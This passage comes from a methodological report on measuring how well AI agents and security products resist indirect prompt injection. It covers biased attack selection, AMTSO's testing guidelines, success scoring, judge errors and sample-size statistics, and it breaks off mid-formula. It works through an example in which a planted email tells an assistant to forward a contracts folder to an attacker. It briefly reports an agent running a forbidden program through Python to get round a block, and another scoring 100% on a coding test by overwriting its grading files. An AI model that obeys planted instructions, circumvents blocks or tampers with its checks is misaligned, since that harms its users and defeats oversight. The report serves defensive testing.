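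*Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) proposes an "adaptive, isolated-variable method" drawn from a study of 14 models. Isolating the model as the variable means holding everything else constant, but an adaptive attacker sends each model different text. A tester therefore has to choose whether to hold constant the attacks or the effort that goes into them.

### Whose weaknesses the attacks target

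If a laboratory spends a month finding attacks that beat model A and then replays them on model B, every attack in the set works on A by construction. B may look safer only because the laboratory didn't spend a month looking for attacks that beat B.

The competition data show how much this can matter. The analysis team replayed 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models. None of the attacks that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. The 44 that had beaten Opus worked on every other model, at rates between 44% and 81%, and at least half worked again on Opus. Opus was the hardest of the 13 models to break, but a test built only from the Qwen attacks would have made it look invulnerable, and one built only from the Opus attacks could have ranked it in the middle.

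A second pattern in the ART data is that models from the same developer tend to share weaknesses. Both patterns apply to the Trajectory Labs comparison, so its attacks, which were optimised against an older Claude model, could still have put either side at a disadvantage.

Replaying the same set of attacks on every model is still useful if the attacks come from many sources. The set should include equal numbers of attacks developed against each model in the comparison, or only attacks developed against other models. The pooled competition set met neither condition. It included up to nine successful attacks for each model and scenario, so most of its 2,679 attacks were developed against the weaker models and 44 were developed against Opus. The attacks were also replayed on the models they had originally beaten.

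The alternative is equal effort, in which the attacker starts afresh on each model with the same information, time and number of tries. Competitions rarely achieve this. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro received about 19,600 attempts, while Opus received about 12,000. Four people wrote all the attacks in four of the five groups of near-identical attacks that worked across scenarios, so a model's score could depend on whether one of them happened to pick it. OpenAI's o3 entered the 2025 contest late, after participants had learned what worked, and *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* cautions that this may have inflated its attack success rate.

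Attack programs make it easier to put equal effort into testing each model. The agent-swarm study found that an attacker does better if it keeps a database of successful strategies and updates it during testing. The tester should reset this database for each model, or later models will face an attacker with strategies built up against earlier ones. Running at least two different attackers also helps, since one may happen to work unusually well against a particular model. Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living* reported early results from three leading models playing both attacker and defender, in which the choice of attacker mattered as much as the choice of defender.

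A cross-transfer table puts both kinds of evidence side by side. Here is an invented one, with attacks developed against models A, B and a third model, C, that is outside the comparison:

| Attacks developed against | Success on A | Success on B |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 45% |
| Model B | 10% | 60% |
| Model C | 12% | 30% |

Model A is probably more resistant than B, although it looks slightly weaker in the first row. Each model does worst on attacks aimed at it, so it is fairer to compare how each does on attacks aimed at the other. Attacks aimed at A succeed against B 45% of the time, while attacks aimed at B succeed against A 10% of the time. Attacks aimed at C also succeed more often against B than against A. The table should also state how many tries it took to find each group of attacks, because a model with 50 successful attacks in 500 tries is much easier to attack than one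 with 50 in 50,000.

Counts of broken cases need the same care as rates. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), which compares kinds of attack instead of models, counts a case as broken if any attack on it succeeds. A kind with more attacks per case has more chances to succeed, so the paper repeats the count with the same number of attacks per case for each kind.

### AMTSO's guidelines for agentic products

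Every attack in a set must be able to do harm. Anti-malware testers learned this from samples that turned out to be harmless, such as the empty files Cylance gave a customer. AMTSO has applied the lesson to agents.

AMTSO's newest working group, the AI Security Working Group, wrote the *Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products* in a few months. AMTSO released a draft in June (AMTSO, 2026), took comments from members and non-members until 20 July, and adopted the final text on 2 September. The rules below come from the June draft, version 0.1, so details may differ from the final text.

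The draft names 14 contributors, including people from the laboratories AV-TEST, AVLab and SecureIQLab and from security vendors such as Gen Digital, F-Secure and OPSWAT. None of them represents a company that develops the leading AI models, which is a pity, because those companies decide what a tester can observe and when a model changes.

The guidelines cover products that claim to protect agents, whether they sit in the browser, in front of the model, on the user's computer or inside the agent platform. They sort attacks by how the malicious influence arrives or does its damage: through direct input, content the agent reads, tools and extensions, outgoing actions, or memory and messages between agents. They explicitly exclude tests of how well the model alone resists manipulation.

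A product gets credit for preventing the harm at any point in the chain. If it lets the planted email through but stops the contracts from leaving, it has still protected the user. AMTSO also asks testers not to build a set of attacks around one vendor's design, one model or one type of injection, or give disproportionate weight to scenarios from any single vendor.

### Baseline checks, inactive scenarios and resets

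Under the draft's validity rule, an attack normally counts only if it works without the product. The tester therefore first runs every scenario with the product switched off. Legitimate tasks should finish, and attacks should reach their goal. An attack that fails this check can't count as one the product missed, though it may still serve as a harmless control.

Scenarios can also stop working during a test. The server meant to receive stolen files may go offline, a malicious tool may no longer load, or an update may cause the model to ignore the attack. AMTSO calls such scenarios inactive unless the tester can safely simulate the missing part and confirm the harm. The draft therefore recommends repeating the baseline check after the protected run.

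Suppose 100 attacks work at the start, but a model update disables 20 of them before the tester has run those 20 with the product. The product stops 60 of the other 80. A tester who only counts harmful outcomes sees 80 of the 100 attacks fail and reports 80% protection. The second baseline check shows that 20 attacks had stopped working because of the update, so the correct figure is 60 out of 80, or 75%.

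One baseline run per scenario isn't enough, because agents are inconsistent. Many successful attacks from the competition failed when the team reran them on the same model. If every attack in a set works only half the time, those that pass the baseline check will still fail about half the time in the protected run, so a product that does nothing will appear to prevent about 50% of them. The tester should run each baseline several times, compare success rates with and without the product, and look for evidence that the product intervened. The draft's separate outcome categories for prevention and model refusal also help distinguish the product's effect from the agent's own behavior.

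Between scenarios, the tester should normally reset the agent's conversation and short-term memory, the local files, the test database, the tool servers and the outside services that the agent contacts. Otherwise a note planted in one scenario could cause a failure in the next, or a file that the agent deleted in the first run could make the second attack impossible. Some attacks depend on persistence, such as one in which a tool behaves well for a week and then changes. Wiping the security product's memory between the two stages would leave it unable to detect the change, so the tester has to preserve that state and describe it in the report.

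### Why the validity rule would bias a comparison of models

In a test of a product, it makes sense to drop attacks that the model resists unaided, because they leave the product nothing to stop, but in a comparison of models, the tester wants to measure that resistance.

Take two invented models and 100 scenarios. Attacks succeed against A in 10 scenarios and against B in 60, including 8 in which both fail. The attack success rates are 10% and 60%. The result changes completely if the tester filters the scenarios:

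| Scenarios kept | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 10% | 60% |
| Those that work on A (10) | 100% | 80% |
| Those that work on at least one (62) | 16% | 97% |
| Each model's own successes | 100% | 100% |

The second row reverses the ranking. A tester could easily cause this by accident if they developed the scenarios with A as the baseline model and discarded whatever didn't work.

Testers of models still need to check that every scenario can cause harm. They can do this without running any of the models being compared, by replacing the model with a short script that carries out the attacker's instructions. The scenario is valid if the script can open the folder and send the files, and broken for every model if it can't. A valid scenario stays in the set for every model, including those that never fall for the attack.

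Filtering scenarios by difficulty raises a similar problem. For a contest between 22 teams' agents, Lambda and the University of California, Berkeley kept only scenarios that separated strong attackers and defenders from weak ones. This is a sensible way to rank contestants, but it removes the scenarios that every agent survives and those that none does, so success rates on the rest are weak evidence of how secure any agent is.

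### A selection procedure

The laboratory in the previous section had four models and 100 scenarios. It could divide its attacks into three parts:

| Part | Scenarios | Attacks | Who knows them beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 40 | Fixed | Everyone |
| Held-out | 60 | Fixed, including some classes of attack absent from the public part | The laboratory |
| Adaptive | 30 of the held-out scenarios | Written during the test, with two attackers and 100 tries each per scenario and model | Nobody |

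Other people can rerun the public part, and the held-out part shows whether a good public score reflects real resistance. In Lambda's contest, one team fell at least 13 places between the public leaderboard and the held-out one, and another rose at least 13. The team that fell had built an attacker that recognised the type of scenario and chose a specialised attack for it, while the team that rose had used general strategies.

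The laboratory should first assign scenarios to the two parts at random, so that the parts are comparable, and then add the extra classes of attack to the held-out part. Holding back only reworded versions of public attacks is too weak a test. *CounterSteer* (2026), a study of a defense, held out individual samples, whole families of attack templates and an entire level of claimed authority.

The test plan should state where the scenarios came from and how much each group counts. For example, the laboratory might write 50, adapt 30 from published research and accept 20 from vendors, with no more than five from any one vendor. It should set the weights for different harms before it sees any scores. Equal weights are a reasonable default, but CAISI found that success rates varied widely between attacker goals, and that sending a harmless email is not as serious a failure as sending out a user's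 files. The laboratory should therefore provide the results for each goal beside the average.

The laboratory then checks every scenario with the script, confirms that each model can finish the legitimate task, and repeats both checks at the end. If a scenario has stopped working, the laboratory removes it for all four models or for none.

The adaptive part needs at most 4 × 30 × 2 × 100 = 24,000 tries, and fewer if the attackers stop at their first success. A laboratory that can't run that many should cut the number of scenarios or tries equally for every model. Both attackers start from the same material for each model, with no memory of the previous one, and the laboratory records success after 1, 10 and 100 tries. Finally, it replays each successful attack on the other three models to fill in the cross-transfer table.

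By then, the vendors of hosted models have received the text of every held-out attack. The laboratory can reuse the scenarios in its next test but should write new attacks for them.

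## Deciding what counts as a successful attack

After running the attacks, the laboratory must decide which of its thousands of logs record a success. Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, scored the logs of 258 attack runs in two ways. The first rule counted an attack as successful if the agent used a tool that the attacker wanted it to use, which gave an attack success rate of 21.7%. The second rule also required the agent to use the tool as the attacker intended, for example by emailing the attacker's address, which gave a rate of 1.2%. The first rule wrongly counted 53 runs as successes, because users' legitimate tasks often needed the same tools.

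### One attempted theft, several scores

Suppose a laboratory sends an assistant the email that tells it to forward the contracts folder, and runs this attack 100 times with a security product checking the assistant's outgoing messages. The results below are invented, and the last column gives the closest outcome category in AMTSO's June draft.

| How the run ended | Runs | Closest AMTSO category |
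|---|---|---|
| The model ignored the instruction | 52 | Model refusal |
| The model warned the user about the email and sent nothing | 18 | Model refusal |
| The model tried to obey but failed to attach the files | 6 | None |
| The model tried to send the files and the product blocked it | 10 | Prevented |
| The files left, and the product raised an alert afterward | 5 | Detected but not prevented |
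| The files left, although the model called the email suspicious | 2 | Model recognition |
| The files left without any warning | 7 | Missed or successful attack |

The attack success rate is 30% if an attempt counts as a success, 14% if the files have to leave, and 7% if they have to leave without a warning. A tester comparing models should use the 30% figure, because a block by the product or a failed attachment doesn't show that the model resisted. Someone buying the complete assistant needs the 14% figure.

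The 7% comes from a rule like the one in the competition that CAISI analysed, where an attack usually had to stay hidden from the user to count as a success. Concealment is worth measuring. Shaw ran 43 attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra without any defense, and in the only one that worked, the agent sent the data out and told the user only that the legitimate task was done. But concealment works better as a second score than as a condition for success, because warning a company after its contracts have been sent out doesn't undo the loss.

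Completing the user's task does not show that the attack failed. *SecPO* (2026) studied a model trained to resist injections and examined 140 attacks that still worked. In 75 of them, the agent also completed the user's task.

The tester also has to decide when to check for harm. *ANGLER* (Huang, Lu et al., 2026) attacked web agents on nine simulated websites and counted an attack as successful only if the harm was still in place when the run ended. A separate check recorded harm that had disappeared by then. Judging success at the end of the run is reasonable for an account setting that the agent changes and then restores. It would be too lenient for a theft, since a stranger may copy a secret before the agent deletes the post containing it. The tester should count a theft as successful as soon as the data is sent or posted.

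### Model refusals and product credit

AMTSO's draft has a sixth category, "inconclusive", for runs where the evidence is missing or contradictory. Leaving out such runs without saying so can make an agent look more secure than it is. If the logs for ten of the 52 runs in the first row were missing, the true theft rate could be from 14% to 24%.

The categories were written for security products, and two rows of the table fit them badly. In one, the model ignores an instruction without comment, which is not quite a refusal. In the other, the model obeys the instruction but mishandles the attachment. No category covers that outcome, and testers should add one, since neither the model nor the product should get credit for it.

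In the table, the model made a workable attempt to send the files in 24 runs, and the product stopped 10 of those attempts, or 42%. A tester who credited the product with every run in which the files weren't sent would report 86%. That figure would rise if the laboratory switched to a more resistant model, even though the product hadn't changed. This is why AMTSO credits the product for a refusal only if the product demonstrably caused it, for example by removing the planted text or marking it as untrusted. Under the draft, an alert that arrives after the data has left also doesn't count as prevention, though it can still help a company respond.

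*Prismata* (2026) reports that its defense for web agents reduced the average attack success rate from 85.5% to 0.7%, but actively neutralised only 93.1% of attacks. Most of the rest failed anyway because the agent ignored them.

In *ceLLMate* (2025), the developers of a sandbox for browser agents tested it by replacing the hijacked agent with a script that carried out the attacker's steps. The sandbox blocked all 12 attacks, and because a script can't refuse, none of those results could be due to a model's refusal. But a fixed script also doesn't look for a way around a block, as the agent in Qwen Code did when it ran a forbidden program through Python.

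None of this applies to a test of a complete agent. Its maker chose both the model and the safeguards, and the user is equally safe whichever one stopped the theft, so the tester can credit both in the score. The tester should still record which one stopped the attack, because an agent protected mostly by its model could become much less safe when the maker switches to a cheaper model.

### When a weak agent looks secure

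The six failed attachments in the table are a small example of a larger problem. Stealing data can take several correct steps in a row, and a model that can't complete them will have a low attack success rate even if it tries to follow the attacker's instructions. In *WASP*, a test of web agents by Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), attacks partly succeeded in up to 86% of cases, but the agents often failed to finish the attacker's task. The researchers call this "security by incompetence". *I-HITL* (2026) also found that some more recent models tried to carry out the attacker's task and failed, particularly in account takeovers, which needed more steps than the study's other attacks.

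An agent that is secure only because it fails to complete attacks is likely to lose that security when the model improves. Suppose model A follows the planted instruction in 40 of 100 runs but completes the theft in only 8, while model B follows it in 10 and completes the theft in 9. A looks slightly safer. If the next version of each model follows the instruction just as often but is more competent, A's theft rate could rise to 40%, while B's could reach only 10%.

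Testers can therefore score separately whether the agent follows the attacker's instruction and whether it completes the harm. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) explains that *WASP* does this with an intermediate rate, which counts agents that the attack diverts at any point, and an end-to-end rate, which counts those that finish the attacker's task. Huang and colleagues recorded whether the agent clicked a planted button or link. With pop-ups, agents clicked 52.4% of the time, but the attack succeeded only 17.1% of the time.

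The two scores can also show differences that are lost in a single figure. In Huang and colleagues' tests, the overall attack success rates for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 were close, at 17.2% and 15.2%. But Sonnet 4.5 clicked the planted content 69.1% of the time, and Sonnet 5.5 only 1.9%. The overall rates included attacks written into the user's own request, which succeeded against Sonnet 5.5 32.9% of the time. These rates would therefore mislead a reader interested only in indirect prompt injection.

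Another remedy is to check that the model can carry out the harmful steps when it has permission. In a sealed test environment, the user openly asks the assistant to send a file from the contracts folder to an address that the laboratory controls. The request should sound routine, so that the tester doesn't mistake a refusal for incompetence. A failed attack is decent evidence of resistance if the model completes this task nine times out of ten, but the attack success rate means very little if it succeeds only once in ten tries.

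Shaw used a simpler check of ten trivial tool-using tasks. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B failed all ten, so Shaw treats its security as "unmeasurable rather than secure". Gemma 4 12B passed all ten. An earlier report had concluded that it couldn't use tools, but only because the test environment lacked the files that the tasks needed. However, a model could pass ten trivial tasks and still be unable to take over an account, so it is better to test the steps that each attack requires.

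Benign task completion is a useful third check. Llama 3.1 8B had a 0% attack success rate in Shaw's test, which is hard to attribute to incompetence because the model completed 91.7% of the legitimate tasks and opened the planted text in 41 of the 43 attacks. Shaw still declines to call it safe, because the attacks were fixed and fairly subtle, and cruder or adaptive ones might have worked.

### Programs, language models and people as judges

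For most thefts, the best way to judge success is with a program that checks what changed in the environment, such as whether the attacker's server received the file. Hofer and colleagues prefer such checks wherever possible because they catch side effects that the agent never mentions and work regardless of the route it took. The checks also take few resources to run and give the same answer every time.

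A test can be consistently wrong about whether an attack succeeded. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and applies it to ten popular tests of agents. Seven had flaws in how they scored success. The team also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, in which agents try to break into web applications. CVE-Bench had counted one type of database attack as successful whenever a certain command appeared in the log, even if the command never ran, which overstated success by 32.5%. In OSWorld, a test of computer use, changes to website layouts since its release had broken the checks for 13 of 46 browser tasks, which made one agent's score 28 points too low.

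The checklist advises testers to cover every outcome that should count as a successful attack and to check for changes to things that should have stayed the same. In the contracts scenario, a scoring program that checks only outgoing email would miss an assistant that shares the folder by link or attaches a file to a calendar invitation. The agent must also have no access to the scoring program. Zhu, Jin and colleagues found that an agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a programming test, by overwriting the files that graded it.

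For some goals, a program cannot check whether the attack succeeded. Whether a reply would work as a phishing message, for example, depends on its wording, so Hofer and colleagues use a language model to judge such cases and calibrate it against examples labelled by people. The judge has to distinguish the agent's own words from attacker's text that the agent repeated. Otherwise, an agent that quotes the planted email to warn the user could count as compromised. The judge also reads the attack and might be manipulated by it, so the checklist calls for judges that can withstand hostile input.

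Researchers usually check the other judges against people, but people are slow and disagree with each other. *MobileWorldSafety* (2026), a test of agents that operate Android apps, sensibly has a program check the final state first and a language model judge only the runs that remain ambiguous. A human expert relabelled 76 of those runs and agreed with the model on 70. Most of the disagreements were about whether the agent had read the planted text before it stopped.

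Other audits give similar figures. People confirmed 89.3% of 150 judgments in *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) and agreed with the judge on 96 of 100 runs in *SynChain* (2026). *LITMUS* (2026), which tests whether agents carry out harmful requests on a real operating system, compared two automated judges on 351 cases. The judge that examined the system's state agreed with people slightly more than the judge that read the agent's replies (Cohen's kappa of 0.960 against 0.918, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The choice of judge can also affect the reported success rate. *INFUSE* (2026) reports an average attack success rate of 19.6% with a language model as judge and 15.4% with a rule-based check.

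The direction of the errors matters as well as their number. All four errors in *SynChain* were false alarms, meaning the judge reported a success where people found none. The paper's statistical test found no evidence of a systematic difference (p = 0.125), but it couldn't have detected one, because 0.125 is the lowest p-value the test can produce with only four disagreements. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) audited two judges, which agreed with people 94% and 98% of the time, and again every error was a false alarm. Half of each sample was reported successes, so about 12% and 4% of the reported successes were wrong.

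### What a small error does to a low score

Suppose attacks on a model succeed in 5% of runs. The judge has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning it flags 90% of the real successes, and it wrongly flags 4% of the failed attacks. In 1,000 runs, it flags 45 of the 50 real successes and 38 of the 950 failures. The measured success rate is therefore 8.3%, and almost half of the 83 flagged attacks actually failed.

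The same judge barely changes a weak model's score, turning a true attack success rate of 50% into 47%, but it makes the robust model look two-thirds more vulnerable than it is. This matters most for the leading models, since the top five on PromptArmor's leaderboard have attack success rates from 2.4% to 10%. PromptArmor lists deterministic verification as part of its method. Using the judge in this example instead would turn true rates of 2.4% and 10% into 6.1% and 12.6%.

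If the tester knows both error rates, the calculation can run backward:

true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

Here that gives (8.3 − 4) ÷ (90 − 4), or 5%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) develops a correction for these errors, with confidence intervals that also reflect the limited size of the human-labelled sample. This limited size can add a lot of uncertainty. If the 4% comes from 8 false alarms among 200 failed attacks, the real false-alarm rate could plausibly be from 2% to 8%, and the corrected attack success rate from below 1% to about 7%.

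The correction also fails if the judge's error rates differ between models. For example, attacks on two models might both succeed 5% of the time, but the judge's false-alarm rate might be 1% for the model that silently ignores planted text and 6% for the one that quotes it in warnings. With 90% sensitivity, the judge would report success rates of about 5.5% and 10.2%, a difference caused entirely by the models' writing styles.

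### Checking the judge

A single agreement figure can't reveal these problems. When 5% of attacks succeed, a judge that always answers "failed" agrees with people 95% of the time. The laboratory should instead measure both kinds of error for each model:

1. Write down the success rule with borderline examples, such as an email that the agent drafts but never sends.
2. Draw a separate sample for each model. For the model with 83 reported successes in 1,000 runs, people could check all 83, plus a random 200 of the other 917.
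3. Have two people label every sampled run independently, without seeing the judge's verdict or the model's name. A third person settles disagreements, and the laboratory reports how often the first two disagreed. *LITMUS* used two labellers per case, while *MobileWorldSafety* relied on one expert.
4. Calculate the error rates, allowing for the uneven sampling. Suppose people reject 38 of the 83 reported successes and find one missed success among the 200. That one case represents about 4.6 in the full 917. The model therefore has about 50 real successes, and the judge has a sensitivity of about 91% and a false-alarm rate of 4%.
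5. Freeze the judge's model version and instructions, and repeat the check if either changes.

So few attacks on robust models are reported as successful that people can check them all. This removes the false alarms, so only the missed successes have to be estimated. A laboratory short of money should pay for these checks before paying people to label more runs from weak models.

### False positives, approvals and the agent that refuses everything

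An agent that refuses every request would rank first in any ranking based on attack success rate alone. *CapLite* (2026) describes a less extreme case, a defense for agents built on small models. No attack succeeded against it in 13,935 attempts, but the protected agents completed only 29.0% of users' tasks while under attack, compared with 50.2% without the defense. Some users might accept that trade-off for a payments agent, but few would for an assistant that summarises email.

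Testers should measure how often an agent completes benign tasks both with and without attacks, because an attack can disrupt the agent's work without achieving the attacker's goal. Huang and colleagues' attacks reduced average completion from 61.9% to 44.4%.

The benign tasks also need proper scoring. τ-bench's airline tasks include many impossible requests, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the test counts them as passed if the booking database stays the same. Zhu, Jin and colleagues showed that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent running on GPT-4o. Every security comparison should include a do-nothing agent as a control, because the scoring is broken if that agent passes any benign tasks.

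Completion criteria can also be too lenient for agents that do act. *Beyond Task Completion* rescored customer-service runs so that an agent passed only if it had also followed the required procedures. In the retail tasks, GPT-5's pass rate fell from 79% to 58%. Mistral's model fell from 68% to 16%, which put it behind Kimi K2, which it had originally beaten. Shaw's otherwise careful test has a similar weakness. It counts a legitimate task as done if the agent called all the required tools, regardless of how it used them, so an assistant that emailed the right report to the wrong person would pass.

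False positives need their own count, because a task can fail without being blocked. In Shaw's tests, GPT-5.6 Terra failed 7.7% of legitimate tasks with no defense and 11.5% when a second model reviewed its tool calls. Only the difference, two tasks out of 52, can be attributed to the reviewer. Under AMTSO's draft, testers should report false positives separately from attack scores and look for them in authorised work that resembles an attack, such as a bulk export to an approved internal address or a developer-requested scan for passwords.

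The test plan should therefore set a minimum for benign task completion, and the ranking should exclude agents that fall below it. Without a minimum, an average of the two scores can still mislead. An agent that stops every attack and finishes 40% of its tasks averages 70, the same as one that stops 60% of attacks and finishes 80% of its tasks, but few people would consider the two equally good.

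User approvals are the hardest outcome to classify. AMTSO counts a request for approval as prevention, but asks testers to distinguish it from automatic blocking and to describe whether the prompt tells the user enough to make a good decision. For example, the user needs to see "Send 14 contracts to an address you have never written to?" rather than "Allow the assistant to send an email?" The laboratory should record attacks that stop at an approval request as a separate outcome and state how the simulated user answered. It should also count the requests that the agent makes during legitimate work, because a user who is tired of frequent requests may approve anything.

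## How many scenarios and repeated runs are needed

Even with a perfect judge, an attack success rate depends partly on luck, because an agent can behave differently each time it attempts the same task. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three models in two coding harnesses at two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. They ran each combination ten times on the 500 repair tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The share of tasks solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between a combination's best and worst passes. Setting the temperature to zero didn't remove the variation. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the model's reasoning was identical for the first 93 tokens (word fragments). Then, in one run, the agent searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while in the other it searched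 the whole directory and solved the task.

More testing averages out this luck, but repeating old scenarios is much less effective than adding new ones.

### What new scenarios and repeated runs each buy

An attack success rate can vary because the laboratory might have written easier or harder scenarios, and because the agent might have behaved differently in each of them. For n scenarios with m runs each:

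variance of the average rate = σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nm)

Here σ_b² is the variance between scenarios in the attack's chance of success, and σ_w² is the average variance between runs of one scenario. The standard error is the square root of the total, and a 95% interval extends roughly 1.96 standard errors either side of the measured rate. Repeated runs shrink only the σ_w² term, while new scenarios shrink both terms. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example in which the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Asking each question twice cuts the variance by a third, asking four times cuts it by half, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds.

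Miller, who works at Anthropic, also advises against lowering the temperature to make scores steadier. Lowering it changes the behavior under test and can turn variation between runs into variation between questions, which repeated runs can't reduce.

Whether the σ_b² term belongs in the interval depends on the claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the exact questions in a test, so only variation between runs counts. Generalized accuracy is performance on all the similar questions the test might have included, so variation between questions counts too. NIST points out that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized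 accuracy. Buyers of an agent usually need the generalized figure, because attackers won't limit themselves to the laboratory's scenarios.

Advice on sample size can mislead readers who don't distinguish between repeating the same tasks and testing on different ones. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point difference between two agents takes about nine passes over the 500 tasks per agent, and a 1-point difference takes 36. Those passes would establish which agent is better at these 500 tasks, but the other agent might do better on a different 500.

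The two variances also determine ρ, the correlation between runs of the same scenario:

ρ = σ_b² ÷ (σ_b² + σ_w²)

It is 0 if every scenario is equally hard and 1 if each scenario always ends the same way. From ρ, a tester can calculate the design effect, a standard tool in survey statistics:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Dividing the total number of runs by the design effect gives the number of independent runs that would carry the same information. With 50 scenarios, 20 runs of each and a ρ of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, so the 1,000 runs are worth about 149. Other ways of spending a budget give very different results:

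| Scenarios | Runs of each | Total runs | Equivalent independent runs (ρ = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 149 |
| 50 | 40 | 2,000 | 157 |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 299 |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 455 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Doubling the runs on the same 50 scenarios adds almost no precision about scenarios of this kind in general. If the measured attack success rate is 10%, the design in the first row gives a margin of about 4.8 percentage points either way for scenarios of this kind, and 1.6 points for the 50 scenarios themselves. Treating the 1,000 runs as independent would give a margin of 1.9 points, which is too narrow for the first estimate and too wide for the second.

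Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measured ρ from 0.30 to 0.77 for agents on GAIA, a set of questions that require reasoning and tools. They recommend spending a fixed budget of runs on as many tasks as possible. That is right when the tasks already exist, but in a security test somebody has to write and check each new scenario. If a scenario costs c times as much as a run, the best number of runs per scenario is about √(c(1 − ρ)/ρ). With a ρ of 0.3, that is five runs when c is 10 and 15 when c is 100.

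Scenarios can be correlated with each other too. A laboratory that writes ten malicious emails and makes ten variants of each has 100 scenarios, but perhaps little more information than ten would give. Qiu (2026) tested this in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, using maths problems generated from templates. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten. With ten templates, 95% intervals that ignored the templates contained the true score only about half the time. Qiu used separate pilot data to estimate a correlation of about 0.74 between problems from the same template, and widened the intervals by the square root of the design effect. They then contained the true score at least 93% of the time. The correlation between repair tasks from the same software repository was only about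 0.04, so a laboratory can't assume that a value from one kind of test applies to another.

Some agent-security researchers already account for such links. *PACE* (2026), a study of a defense for tool-using agents, calculates uncertainty for linked actions by resampling whole episodes, or whole tasks when several attacks share a task. *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026) groups runs that share a modified tool or case.

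### An interval for one model

The usual interval of 1.96 standard errors either side of the measured rate assumes the possible results follow a bell curve. Miller recommends this interval for tests with many questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that many specialised tests are too small for it. In their simulations of tests with 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true rate 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time.

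That error may seem tolerable, but the simulated rates were spread evenly from 0% to 100%. The usual interval is worse for robust agents. If attacks really succeed 2% of the time, 100 independent runs will include no successes about 13% of the time, and the interval will then run from 0% to 0%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. The Wilson interval is:

[p̂ + z²/(2N) ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/N + z²/(4N²))] ÷ (1 + z²/N)

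Here p̂ is the measured rate, N is the number of independent runs, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Five successes in 100 runs give an interval from 2.2% to 11.2%. Rehberger's attack on Claude Code, which worked in three of five runs, gives an interval from 23% to 88%. When scenarios are run repeatedly, a tester can reasonably approximate the interval by replacing N with the equivalent number of independent runs. Testers need to take more care when there are few scenarios or the rates are very low. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, only a Bayesian method designed for clusters performed properly on small clustered samples.

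When no attack succeeds, the useful figure is an upper bound. The tester finds the rate u at which N independent runs would all fail only 5% of the time, so (1 − u)^N = 0.05, and therefore:

u = 1 − 0.05^(1/N), or roughly 3/N

If none of 100 independent runs succeeds, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the success rate is 2.95%. The test of Claude Code's automatic checks found no successes in 72 scenarios run ten times each. The upper bound would be 0.4% if all 720 runs were independent, but 4.1% if every run of a scenario ended the same way, because there would then be only 72 independent results. Where the right bound lies between these depends on ρ, the correlation between runs of the same scenario. The tester has to estimate ρ from other tests, because results with no successes have no variation from which to estimate it.

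Showing that a model's failure rate is low takes far fewer runs than showing that it is lower than another model's. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers two models that produce harmful answers 1% and 0.5% of the time. A test using HarmBench, a well-known set of 400 harmful requests, would detect that difference only 18.7% of the time. A two-sided test, which looks for a difference in either direction, would need about 4,670 requests per model to have an 80% chance of detecting it. But if one model had no failures on 400 independent requests, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 0.75%.

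### Telling two models apart

Before comparing two models, the tester chooses a false-alarm rate, usually 5%, and the power, which is the chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. For separate sets of independent runs, the number needed per model is:

N = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842√(p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B))]² ÷ (p_A − p_B)²

Here p_A and p_B are the true rates, p̄ is their average, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% false-alarm rate, and 0.842 corresponds to 80% power. Distinguishing a 10% rate from a 15% rate takes about 686 independent runs per model. Many studies use far fewer. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026), a study of attacks on agents' memory, used 40 runs per condition, which was enough for the very large effects it found. The paper acknowledges that 40 runs would distinguish 0% from 10% only 21% of the time.

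Testing both models on the same scenarios makes a comparison more precise. Take 200 shared scenarios with one run per model:

| | Attack succeeds on B | Attack fails on B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeds on A | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Attack fails on A | 20 | 160 | 180 |
| Total | 32 | 168 | 200 |

The attack success rates are 10% for A and 16% for B. Treating the two sets of results as independent samples gives the 6-point gap a standard error of √(0.10 × 0.90/200 + 0.16 × 0.84/200), or 3.35 points, and a 95% interval from −0.6 to 12.6 points. The interval includes zero, so a tester might conclude that the models could be equally vulnerable.

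But some scenarios are hard to resist and others are easy, and both models faced the same mix. A paired analysis removes that shared variation. If b is the number of scenarios where only A fell, c is the number where only B fell and n is the total, the interval is:

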